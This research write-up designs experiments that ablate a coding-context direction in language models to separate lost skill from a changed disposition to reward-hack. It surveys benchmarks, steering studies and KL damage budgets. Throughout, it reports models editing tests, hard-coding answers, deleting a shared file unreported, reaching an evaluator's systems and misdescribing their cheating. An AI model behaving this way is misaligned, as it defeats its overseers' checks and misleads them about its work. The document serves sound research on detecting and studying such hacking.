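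When 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rate never went above 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. Answering the questions takes almost no programming skill, so a difference in coding competence can't explain the result.

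However, the cue may have been narrower than coding, because the template closely resembled the insecure training examples. Dubiński and colleagues also trained other models on poisonous fish recipes, and these misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. A model that learned bad habits while training on code could come to associate them with coding contexts in the same way. But their models learned from examples chosen to be bad, while reinforcement learning on programming tasks rewards a model for passing tests, so expecting the same result there is an extrapolation.

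### Taking skill out of a context direction

Suppose the experimenter has a context direction v and a skill direction s, both of length 1. The part of v that lies along s is (v·s)s, and subtracting it gives

v′ = v − (v·s)s

Dividing v′ by its length makes it a unit vector again. The new direction is at right angles to s, so ablating it leaves every activation's component along s unchanged.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the average coding and non-coding activations are 5 units apart along it. If s is (1, 0), then v·s = 0.6 and v′ is (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The averages are 4 units apart along this new direction. In general, removing s from v multiplies the separation by √(1 − (v·s)²), which is 0.8 here but only 0.44 when the overlap v·s is 0.9. An overlap that high means the two sets differ mostly in skill, and a better contrast would help more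 than further subtraction.

If there are several skill directions, the experimenter has to subtract the projection onto the subspace they span. Subtracting the projection onto each direction in turn works only if the directions are at right angles to each other.

Ablating v′ can reduce skill even though v′ is orthogonal to s, because later layers combine the two components nonlinearly. For example, a neuron in the next layer might add the components along v′ and s, subtract 5, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With components of 4 and 3, it outputs 2. Ablating v′ leaves the component along s at 3, but the neuron now outputs zero. If the model needs that neuron to program, it has lost skill. Some skill may also lie in directions that s doesn't cover.

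Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, use a more direct measure of overlap. For each question in a capability test, they compute the gradient of the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations helps the model most. They average it over questions to get a vector d, and define the overlap as

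overlap = |cos(v, d)|

A coding version could compare a correct next step in a program with a wrong one. The measure has the advantage of depending on what changes the model's answers rather than on what the model's activations look like.

Overlap with d still doesn't predict damage well. Ding and colleagues compared two vectors that steer refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, both within five degrees of a right angle to d. The vector with an overlap of 0.078 raised average accuracy on general tests by 1.5 percentage points, while the one with an overlap of 0.086 lowered it by 11.25. They see the higher overlap as consistent with the larger loss, but a difference of 0.008 seems far too small to account for it.

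The formula suggests some reasons for the failure. To a first approximation, steering changes the score by α‖v‖‖d‖cos(v, d), so the damage depends on how far the activations move as well as on the angle. The overlap doesn't include the length of the vector or the coefficient, which was 1 for one method and 20 for the other. Averaging the gradients can also hide damage, since a vector that helps on half the questions and hurts on the other half has an overlap near zero. And an overlap of 0.08 isn't negligible in this model, because two random directions in its 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

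A high overlap is therefore a good reason to reject a direction before running any resource-intensive tests. If the overlap is low, the experimenter still has to measure how well the ablated model programs, because the direction may still be unsafe.

### Ablating to zero or to a mean

After fixing the direction, the experimenter chooses what replaces the component along it. Zero ablation deletes the component, while mean ablation sets it to its average on the comparison inputs, using the offset formula from the first section.

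The choice matters because activations share a large common component whatever the input is about, so they aren't centered on zero. At the last layer of three models, Dang and Ngo found a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 between the average activation on harmless prompts and the average on all prompts. If a direction overlaps with this common component, setting activations along that direction to zero removes part of what all inputs share and makes the model worse at tasks in general.

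They propose a third option, centered ablation, which uses the same subtraction as for skill. It projects the average comparison activation out of the direction and then ablates the new direction to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the average non-coding activation is (2, 1), and taking it out of v gives a new unit direction of about (−0.45, 0.89). The three methods then have these effects:

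| Method | Average coding input (5, 5) | Average non-coding input (2, 1) | Another non-coding input (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Ablation to the mean | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.8, 0.4) |
| Centered ablation | (6, 3) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |

Ablation to zero changes all three inputs, including the two non-coding ones. Ablation to the mean turns the average coding input into the average non-coding input and leaves the average non-coding input unchanged, but it changes the input (4, 2), which has more of the common component than average. Centered ablation leaves both non-coding inputs unchanged. It turns the average coding input into (6, 3), which points the same way as (2, 1) but is three times as long. The model's rescaling step would remove most of that difference in length.

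Removing the common component can severely damage real models. When Dang and Ngo ablated a refusal direction to zero at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, the model got stuck repeating itself on half of the prompts, compared with 1% under centered ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablation to zero substantially changed 44% of the answers to harmless requests, compared with 26% under centered ablation.

Ablation to the mean removed refusal at least as well as centered ablation on most of the eight models tested. However, on the three models where the direction overlapped most with the common component, ablation to the mean rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless answers. An AI judge that compared the rewritten answers with the originals found that most weren't worse. But even rewriting that doesn't make answers worse is a problem for a study of disposition, because it changes the model's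 behavior for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study.

How this carries over to coding is uncertain. Dang and Ngo worked only at the last layer, where an ablation can't affect the computation at any other layer, and a coding experiment would usually intervene earlier. The same method barely worked when they tested it on directions for four emotions. At full strength, it moved the judged emotion of the text by only 2.9 points on average. Their explanation is that refusal depends on a few tokens near the start of an answer, while an emotional tone runs through the whole text. Persistence in a long programming session seems more like a tone than a refusal, so ablating a single direction at the last layer may have little effect on it.

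Mean ablation is still the most natural choice for a coding direction, for the reason given in the first section. The mean should be computed over comparison inputs from the same contrast used to find the direction. If that contrast is agentic coding against chat, the mean should come from programming requests in chat, so that the ablated activations still resemble those of a model working on code.

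Centered ablation is a useful check on the result. If the hack rate rises under ablation to zero but not under the other two methods, the cause is more likely to be damage to the common component than a coding disposition.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ablates a coding-context direction in a model trained by reinforcement learning and measures hacking, though one may exist elsewhere. Among related studies, *Breaking Bad* steers a direction for the task going badly, and *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) steers a direction for reward hacking itself.

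The closest study is Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests, which both learned to do. They also built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about non-programming situations, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. In some training runs, they removed any positive component along this direction while the model was generating its attempts, which amounts to capping the component at zero.

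Phi-4-mini's hack rate after training was 72.3% with this intervention and 99.9% without it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 53.4% and 78.9%. To measure skill separately, Wu and Tang stopped the models from editing the tests and counted correct solutions. Phi-4-mini solved 6.1% of the problems with the intervention and 1.2% without it, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 3.0% and 1.9%. So the drop in hacking didn't come from a loss of coding skill. But the intervention took place during training and changed what the models learned, so the result doesn't show how ablating the direction would affect a model that had already learned to hack.

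Wu and Tang also examined directions for code style, verbosity and formality. These three scored between 51 and 57 at separating hacking attempts from honest ones, where 50 is chance, while the shortcut direction scored 97. Coding directions could still influence hacking, because every attempt in the comparison was a programming attempt. A signal that marks the context as coding would be high in all of them, so it couldn't separate hacks from honest solutions even if the model never hacked without it. Only ablating the signal could show whether hacking depends on it.

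## Choosing tasks that separate inability from unwillingness

After choosing a coding direction and a way to ablate it, an experimenter needs tasks on which lost skill and a changed disposition lead to different results. No single kind of task guarantees this, because cheating also takes skill, so it makes sense to combine several kinds.

| Task | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
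| Original problem | How often the model solves it honestly | Whether failures come from too little skill or too little effort |
| Impossible twin of the same problem | How often the model hacks when no honest solution exists | Whether the model saw the contradiction and was able to write a hack |
| Solvable problem with a planted shortcut | Whether the model takes the shortcut or the honest route | Whether the honest route was within its reach |
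| Easy problem with a planted shortcut | How often the model hacks when it could have solved the problem | What it does when stuck |
| Problem with a failure that is easy to miss | Whether the model checks its work | Whether it missed the failure or ignored it |

### Original problems and their impossible twins

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming problems impossible by changing their tests. A one-off twin changes the expected result of one test. A conflicting twin keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result. For the Roman numeral converter, the one-off twin might expect MCMXCV for 1994, and the conflicting twin would expect both MCMXCIV and MCMXCV. A program can pass all the tests only by violating the written specification, which the instructions tell the model to put first, so the pass rate on the twins is the hack rate.

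The benchmark has 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks in real repositories. Each problem has both kinds of twin. Zhong and colleagues ran the SWE-bench twins against the original human fix and against an empty change, and discarded any twin that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off twins and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they couldn't check those twins the same way.

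In the formula for the hack rate, p is zero on the twins for every model, before and after ablation, so the hack rate equals h_fail. The term for lost skill, (p₀ − p₁)(h_fail − h_able), is also zero, so a change in the hack rate can't come from the model failing more often.

A change in the model's behavior can still come from lost skill, because the model has to notice that the tests contradict the specification. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make the web framework Django stop relying on outdated option names, but a twin test required the outdated name to take precedence. The model wrote code that preferred the outdated name and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

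Writing the hack also takes skill. A single hard-coded answer for 1994 passes the one-off twin but not the conflicting one, which requires two different answers to the same input. To pass the conflicting twin, a model has to edit the tests, write code that counts calls and returns different values on successive ones, or return an object that compares equal to anything. GPT-5 and o3 used a wide range of such methods on the conflicting SWE-bench twins, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

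Unless the model edits or disables the tests, its program also has to pass all the unaltered ones. Suppose a model adds a hack to 40% of the twins where its program passes all the unaltered tests, and to none of the others. If ablation cuts the share of twins where it passes those tests from 80% to 50%, its hack rate falls from 32% to 20% with no change in disposition.

This may partly explain why models hacked the twins of easy SWE-bench problems more often than those of hard ones, contrary to most of the earlier evidence on difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that even cheating takes longer when the model has to understand more of the codebase. Under either explanation, losing skill would lower the hack rate. A fall in hacking on the twins after ablation could therefore come from lost skill or a changed disposition, so a rise is better evidence that the disposition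 changed.

An experimenter can measure hacking skill separately from willingness by telling the model to make the tests pass by any means. The prompt experiments in ImpossibleBench come close to this. On the conflicting versions of LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 hacked up to 92% under loose prompts but 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. So GPT-5 was able to hack at least 92% of the problems. If ablation left that rate unchanged but raised the strict-prompt rate to 20%, a change in the model's ability to hack would be an unlikely explanation for the increase.

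A general relation between capability and hacking can't replace these measurements, because researchers disagree about what it is. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally hacked more. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link among five newer models in cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes the results as mixed.

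A model can also pass the visible tests on the original problems by cheating. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors look for cheating in runs that passed the original tests, then read some of the flagged runs themselves and found that most of these were cheating. Holding back some of the tests until the run is over would catch much of the special-casing.

### A steering study that used paired problems

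Meek and colleagues used this paired design with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They steered hacking directions rather than a coding direction, but their study is a good template for an ablation experiment because it measures hacking and solving on matched problems. They ran 30 conflicting LiveCodeBench twins and their 30 originals twice each, so every rate comes from 60 runs. Without steering, the model hacked 27% of the twins and solved 75% of the originals.

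They tested three kinds of vector. The first is the difference between hacking and declining described earlier. The second, found by gradient descent, makes sentences committing to a hack less likely and sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely. The third points towards passages in which the model cites a list of integrity rules from its prompt. They also tried the list of rules without steering.

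| Method | Settings tried | Hack rate on twins | Honest submissions on twins | Solve rate on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules in the prompt, no steering | 1 | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Hacking vector, capped | 5 | 0–10% | 67–85% | 72–77% |
| Hacking vector, subtracted | 4 | 0–3% | 77–88% | 70–77% |
| Optimized vector, capped | 3 | 0–3% | 75–83% | 63–70% |
| Optimized vector, added | 3 | 0% | 88–95% | 72–82% |
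| Rule-citing vector, raised to a floor | 3 | 10–22% | 50–62% | 73–82% |
| Rule-citing vector, added | 2 | 3% | 80–83% | 68–72% |

With most methods, hacking nearly disappeared while the solve rate stayed close to 75%, so a general collapse in coding skill can't explain the drop in hacking. Smaller losses of skill are harder to rule out, since the 90% confidence interval for the unsteered solve rate runs from 65% to 83%. The model solved fewer problems under each of the three capped settings of the optimized vector than it did unsteered (66% when pooled), but 60 unsteered runs are too few to show whether this difference is real.

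The column for honest submissions matters because a lower hack rate doesn't always mean more honest work. A submission counts as honest if the final program tries to implement the specification, even though it will fail the tests. Without steering, 13% of runs were neither hacks nor honest submissions, for example because the model never submitted anything. At the mildest cap on the hacking vector, hacks fell by 17 percentage points but honest submissions rose by only 7, so more runs ended as neither. That increase is only six runs, but it would not show up in hack rates alone.

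The choice of problems also affects how far the 27% applies. The model had hacked ten of the 30 problems in an earlier run, and the other 20 were drawn at random from those it hadn't. The vectors depend on an AI judge that labeled which sentences in a transcript expressed hacking. Compared with human labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.784 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that were truly hacking with the share of hacking sentences that the judge flagged. The judge of honest submissions used a different prompt, so this score doesn't measure that judge's accuracy.

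The same design would need more problems to test the ablation of a coding direction, because the expected side effect is a loss of coding skill.

### Planted shortcuts on solvable problems

A planted shortcut gives the model a real choice between solving the problem honestly and using an easier way to get the reward, which the experimenter has added. An impossible twin doesn't offer this choice because it has no honest solution. Examples of planted shortcuts are the hidden solution files in text games and the leaked data in machine-learning tasks described earlier.

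Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted shortcuts in mathematics and programming problems and trained small Qwen2.5 models on them with reinforcement learning. In one mathematics version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In one programming version, the prompt contained a solution and an instruction not to cheat. Other versions had a faulty grader, which accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, or any program containing the word "else".

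Counterfactual tests were used to identify which answers were hacks. If the model failed when the correct hint was replaced with a wrong one, it had been relying on the hint. For the faulty graders, the same answers were graded again with the fault removed.

An ablation experiment could run each problem with no hint, with the correct hint and with a wrong hint. If the ablated model solves a problem in nine of ten runs without a hint but copies a wrong hint in six of ten, it has used a forbidden shortcut on a problem it could solve. If it solves only one in ten without a hint, it could be copying the hint because it already did that before ablation when it couldn't solve a problem. The prompt has to clearly forbid using the hint, because otherwise an honest model may treat it as useful information.

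Easy problems with planted shortcuts give the most direct measurement of h_able. The experimenter finds problems, such as reversing a string, that the ablated model almost always solves without a shortcut, and then adds a shortcut to each. If ablation has only removed skill, the ablated model should hack these problems as rarely as the original model does. The problems should take both models about the same effort, so that the shortcut doesn't save the ablated model more work. The experimenter also has to choose the problems in separate runs from those used to measure hacking, since a problem chosen because of a few lucky successes will look harder when the model tries it again.

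A model that never hacks an easy problem may still hack when it gets stuck, so easy problems can't replace the twins.

Shortcuts outside programming are useful as a control. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* adds actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming completion to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent fine-tuned on a mixture of benign and hacking examples had an exploit rate of 45%, far higher than that of an agent fine-tuned only on hacking examples, even though the second agent had the strongest internal signal for hacking. According to the paper, such a signal may have no visible effect where the environment offers no shortcut.

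Household chores take no programming skill. If ablating a coding direction raised cheating on chores, the cause couldn't be lost coding skill or the loss of a mode that operates only during coding. The ablation would probably have changed something more general.

### Noticing a failure

An agent can hand in a broken program because it ignored a failed test or because it never saw the failure. In this part of the battery, the agent succeeds at a task only if it checks for a failure that is easy to miss, such as one failed test among hundreds of lines of output or a script that stops halfway without an error message.

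A task from the company Gray Swan, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), shows why the distinction matters. An agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. If it had determined that the team needed the file, the deletion is evidence about its disposition. But an agent that could no longer check who was using a file might delete it too.

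The transcript shows whether the agent opened the relevant output. To find out whether the agent understood it, the experimenter can copy the run at that point and ask the copy which tests failed, which avoids reminding the original agent. A later section describes a steered agent that reports failed tests as passed, and this check would help there. Questions after the run are less reliable. The Decoder reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, models that had cheated described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

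In one ImpossibleBench experiment, the model could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench twins, this option reduced GPT-5's hack rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 must therefore have been able to recognize the problem in many of the tasks it would otherwise have hacked. But the option may have prompted it to look for errors, so the result doesn't show that it had noticed them in the original runs.

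The model also needs the option to flag the original problems. An ablated model that flags 60% of the twins and 5% of the originals can tell the two apart. If it flags 60% of both, it has probably started giving up regardless of the version.

### Measuring effort

The simplest measures of effort are how many tokens the model writes, how many honest attempts it makes before it stops, and how many times it runs the tests. Damage from ablation can distort all three. Token counts go up when a model gets stuck in a loop. A model that can no longer call the test program runs no tests, however careful it is.

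Counting honest attempts requires reading the changes between submissions. ImpossibleBench allows up to ten submissions, and under the rules of Meek and colleagues, an agent that submits the same honest program ten times still counts as honest. That is reasonable for judging honesty, but the last nine submissions involve no further work on the problem. A resubmission should count as another attempt only if the program changed in a way that could plausibly fix it.

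The length of the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute. Wang and colleagues found that this length changed similarly during training whether or not the model was learning to hack. A model can take the answer from a hint and still write a long derivation, so they developed TRACE, which measures how much of the written reasoning the model needs to get the reward.

TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately at each one, and records the average reward R(x) after a fraction x of the reasoning. The score is the area under this curve:

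TRACE score = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

If a model gets no reward until it has 20% of its reasoning, and the full reward from then on, its score is 0.8. If it needs 90% of its reasoning, the score is 0.1. A high score therefore means the model needed little of its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues classify an answer as a hack if its score is above the model's average before training.

In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE detected hacks in mathematics with an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for an AI monitor that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. These models had learned their hacks in training, and the study didn't steer or ablate any direction.

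An ablated model that can no longer solve a problem gets no reward at any point, so its TRACE score is 0, which would look like great effort. Even when it does succeed, it may need more of its reasoning than the intact model because the problem has become harder for it. TRACE scores are therefore comparable only on problems that both models solve about equally well. They also measure reliance on the written reasoning rather than persistence. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt has shown little persistence, whatever its TRACE score.

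To measure persistence, the experimenter can save each run at the point where the model gave up on a solvable problem, then restart it several times from there with an instruction to continue. If the restarted runs often succeed, the model had the skill but stopped too early. If they almost never succeed, stopping made little difference to the result. This test doesn't apply to the impossible version of a problem, where the model should stop and report the contradiction.

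A steering direction can also directly affect when the model stops. Meek and colleagues computed an "approach to action" direction by comparing activations shortly before the end of a stretch of reasoning with activations much earlier in it. Its cosine with their hacking vector was −0.24, so steering away from hacking also pushed the model somewhat towards finishing and submitting a failing program. This produces more honest submissions on the twins, but it might end the work too early on a hard solvable problem. An experimenter could compute the same overlap for a coding direction and subtract it, as with a skill direction.

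### Checking an instruction in three steps

To separate skill from willingness, the battery should test the same instruction in three ways. Take the rule that the model must not edit the test file:

1. Ask the model to restate the rule and say whether some example actions would break it.
2. Give it a tiny task in which the rule is the only difficulty, such as fixing a spelling mistake in a program while leaving the test file alone.
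3. Check whether it keeps the rule during the full programming task.

If the ablated model does as well as before on the first two checks but breaks the rule more often in the full task, misunderstanding and basic inability are unlikely explanations. The model could still have failed to recall the rule, since long tasks give it more chance to lose track of earlier instructions, and the transcripts that Meek and colleagues used to build their vectors average about 80,000 tokens. Asking a copy of the model to restate the rule just before the violation tests this directly.

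If following a rule takes programming skill, such as a rule that a function must work for every number, the tiny task has to be a function the ablated model can write.

Varying a prompt's wording shows how much of a behavior depends on the instruction. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on LiveCodeBench, all of which banned editing the tests. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance on the original problems, but GPT-5 and o3 hacked more than 85% of the conflicting twins under the two loosest prompts, and 1% and 33% respectively under the strictest. Since the strict prompt didn't make the models better programmers, most of the hacking under the loose prompts came from their interpretation of the task or their tendencies.

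Instructions can also increase hacking. Meek and colleagues added one sentence to the rules prompt, in which the supposed task owner told the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests. This undid most of the reduction in hacking. An ablation experiment should therefore test both models on the same prompts, with more than one wording.

### Why ordinary tasks may yield too few hacks

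The best current models hack too rarely for us to use the simpler test of running the ablated model on ordinary work and counting the hacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists other tracker results: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

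At a low rate, even a large relative change takes many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the model needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. If ablation doubled the hack rate, the experimenter would need about 2,900 runs per version starting from 0.8%, 530 starting from 4.1%, and only 48 starting from the 27% in Meek and colleagues' study. Their original transcripts took about three hours each on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, the comparison starting from 0.8% would take more than 17,000 processor-hours, and the one starting from 27% fewer than 300.

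The most honest models are also closed, so outside researchers can't ablate them. Models with downloadable weights may be easier to study, because researchers can ablate them and because they seem to be dishonest more often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan's rates are in double figures for models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which all release weights.

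A published cheating rate is only a rough guide to what an experimenter will see, because the rate depends on the tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's scenarios but had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The model with the next-lowest rate on CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39%.

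A pilot with the intact model is therefore necessary. The experimenter can adjust the prompt, the shortcut and the number of submissions until the hack rate is close to neither zero nor 100%, then keep these settings fixed for the ablated model. A prompt can easily miss this range. GPT-5's hack rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench twins was 1% with one prompt and 92% with another. A reduction from 1% would be almost impossible to detect, and a rate of 92% leaves little room for an increase. Impossible tasks also need a well-isolated sandbox. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a model working on a task that a configuration error had made unsolvable ran code on an outside service to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

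## Limiting general damage with KL, perplexity and benchmark budgets

The tasks in the last section are informative only if the ablated model can still do most of what the intact one can. Experimenters therefore set a limit on damage, called a budget, and lower the dose until the model stays within it. A budget can limit changes in the model's next-token probabilities, its ability to predict existing text, or its benchmark scores. These checks take far less compute than long agent runs, but a model can pass all of them and still have become worse at programming.

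### KL divergence and perplexity

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a changed set of probabilities q is from the original set p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y. Suppose a line of Python begins "for i in", and the intact model gives "range" a probability of 80%, "enumerate" 15% and "zip" 5%. If ablation changes these to 60%, 30% and 10%, then

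KL = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.09

The divergence is zero if nothing changes, and it is never negative. The order matters, since swapping p and q in this example gives 0.10.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives each token yᵢ the probability q(yᵢ) after seeing the ones before it, then

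perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln q(yᵢ))

A model that gives each of the four tokens in "return a + b" a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2 on them, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. If ablation lowers the probability of "+" to 12.5% and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises to 2.83.

KL measures how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. An ablated model that prefers different but equally good variable names can have a large KL and nearly the same perplexity on human-written code as the intact model. The text used for perplexity should be written by people, because on text generated by the intact model, the average rise in log perplexity equals the KL per token and so adds no information.

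### Damage grows with the square of a small dose

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use a KL budget to compare steering directions fairly. Their main direction makes a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes, so it is not a coding direction. They define the budget as

κ = E[KL(original ‖ steered)]

where E is an average over neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and the comparison covers 16 tokens. For every direction, they search for the dose that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so they can't choose a dose because it produces a striking change in behaviour.

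Steering adds αv to the activations, where α is the dose. Let κ be the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities with and without steering. κ is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. The first term that matters in its Taylor expansion is therefore the one in α², so for a small dose κ grows with the square of the dose.

To find the size of that term, let g be the gradient of ln q(y) with respect to the activation, so that ln q(y) changes at the rate vᵀg as α increases. The second derivative of −ln q(y) is (q′/q)² − q″/q, where the primes mark derivatives with respect to α. Averaging over tokens, weighted by their probabilities, turns the last part into −Σ q″, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the average of (vᵀg)², so

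κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv, with F = E[g gᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each direction. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for an intervention that rescales individual neurons.

A behaviour score b, such as the log-odds of hacking, has no reason to be at its lowest point when α = 0. It therefore changes in proportion to the dose:

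Δb ≈ α vᵀ∇b = √(2κ) · vᵀ∇b / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write an honest fix or a hard-coded answer, and steering adds α to the log-odds of the hard-coded answer. With α = 0.2, the probability of hard-coding rises by 5.0 percentage points and the KL is 0.005. Doubling α to 0.4 roughly doubles the rise in probability, to 9.9 points, but roughly quadruples the KL, to 0.020.

Halving the dose halves the effect and cuts the damage to a quarter. But detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs, so a very strict damage budget requires many more runs.

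The formula is also only an approximation. Luo and colleagues confirmed the square law in 12 fits, but the change in behaviour per unit of √κ was not constant, so they warn against extrapolating from one budget to another. A score can also change a lot before the model's behaviour does. In one of their experiments, with directions learned by fine-tuning, the score kept rising with the dose, but only one direction reached the study's threshold of 10% changed answers, at a KL of 64.66. A model likewise either hacks or doesn't, so a direction could matter for hacking and still leave the hack rate unchanged under a strict budget.

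For ablation, the displacement depends on the input. Partial ablation towards the mean moves each activation by −λ(vᵀh − c)v, where c is the mean component on the comparison inputs. Putting this in place of αv gives

κ ≈ ½ λ² E[(vᵀh − c)² vᵀFv]

The damage depends on both λ and the component's distance from its mean. Full ablation sets λ to 1, which may be too large for the approximation to hold, so the experimenter has to measure κ directly and reduce λ if κ exceeds the budget.

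### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Many studies compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for one unit vector and 0.002 for another. With α = 1, κ is 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The second would need α = 10 to disturb the model as much as the first.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive where this difference comes from. If an intervention changes the activation by δh, then

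KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ

J describes how the remaining layers transform a small change in the activation. H describes how strongly the resulting change in the last layer shifts the token probabilities. If later layers cancel out a change, it doesn't affect these probabilities, however large it was. Usually only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of the sensitivity lies in a few directions.

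They used G to find the least disruptive way to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, five standard steering methods disturbed unrelated tokens a median of 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as their method did for the same change in the verb. Replacing G with ordinary length in their method made the disturbance 1.3 times as large, so the geometry explains only part of the advantage on GPT-2 Small. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the same replacement increased the disturbance by factors of 1.8 and 2.5 at early and middle layers.

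Wu and colleagues use the budget to choose the intervention. They change each neuron roughly in proportion to its benefit for the target behaviour divided by the disturbance it causes. In Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 15.50% to 1.75%, while average capability fell by 1.11 points. Optimizing a coding ablation in this way would reduce the damage, but it would no longer test the effect of removing the coding direction.

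### Neutral prompts or code prompts

Measuring κ only on neutral prompts misses damage to code. Ablation to the mean barely changes activations on these prompts, because their component along a coding direction is already close to its mean. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the average coding input is 5 units above the average non-coding input along v. If neutral prompts typically lie about 0.5 from that average, the squared distance in the formula is about 100 times as large on code. If the model is equally sensitive on both, a low κ of 0.001 on neutral prompts corresponds to about 0.1 on code.

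The choice of test inputs also matters for other directions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, on two Gemma-2 models. Larger doses generally increased both the intended effects and the side effects. When they switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often persisted but the side effects tended to get worse, mainly because answers became less fluent and less relevant. A budget set on the English prompts would therefore have allowed more damage in the other languages than intended.

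General knowledge tests can miss a change in behaviour too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while their accuracy on two such tests typically changed by less than 5%. The paper presents this as evidence that the increase in compliance didn't come from a general loss of ability. This argument is weaker for hacking, because a general knowledge test is weak evidence that a model can still debug a program.

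On code prompts, however, a tight enough KL budget rules out the change that the experiment is looking for, because a disposition to hack consists of probabilities on code. The KL between two models' complete runs is at least as large as the KL between their hack rates. If the intact model hacks in 6% of runs and the budget for a complete run is 0.1, the ablated model's hack rate can't exceed about 22%, whether or not the coding mode exists.

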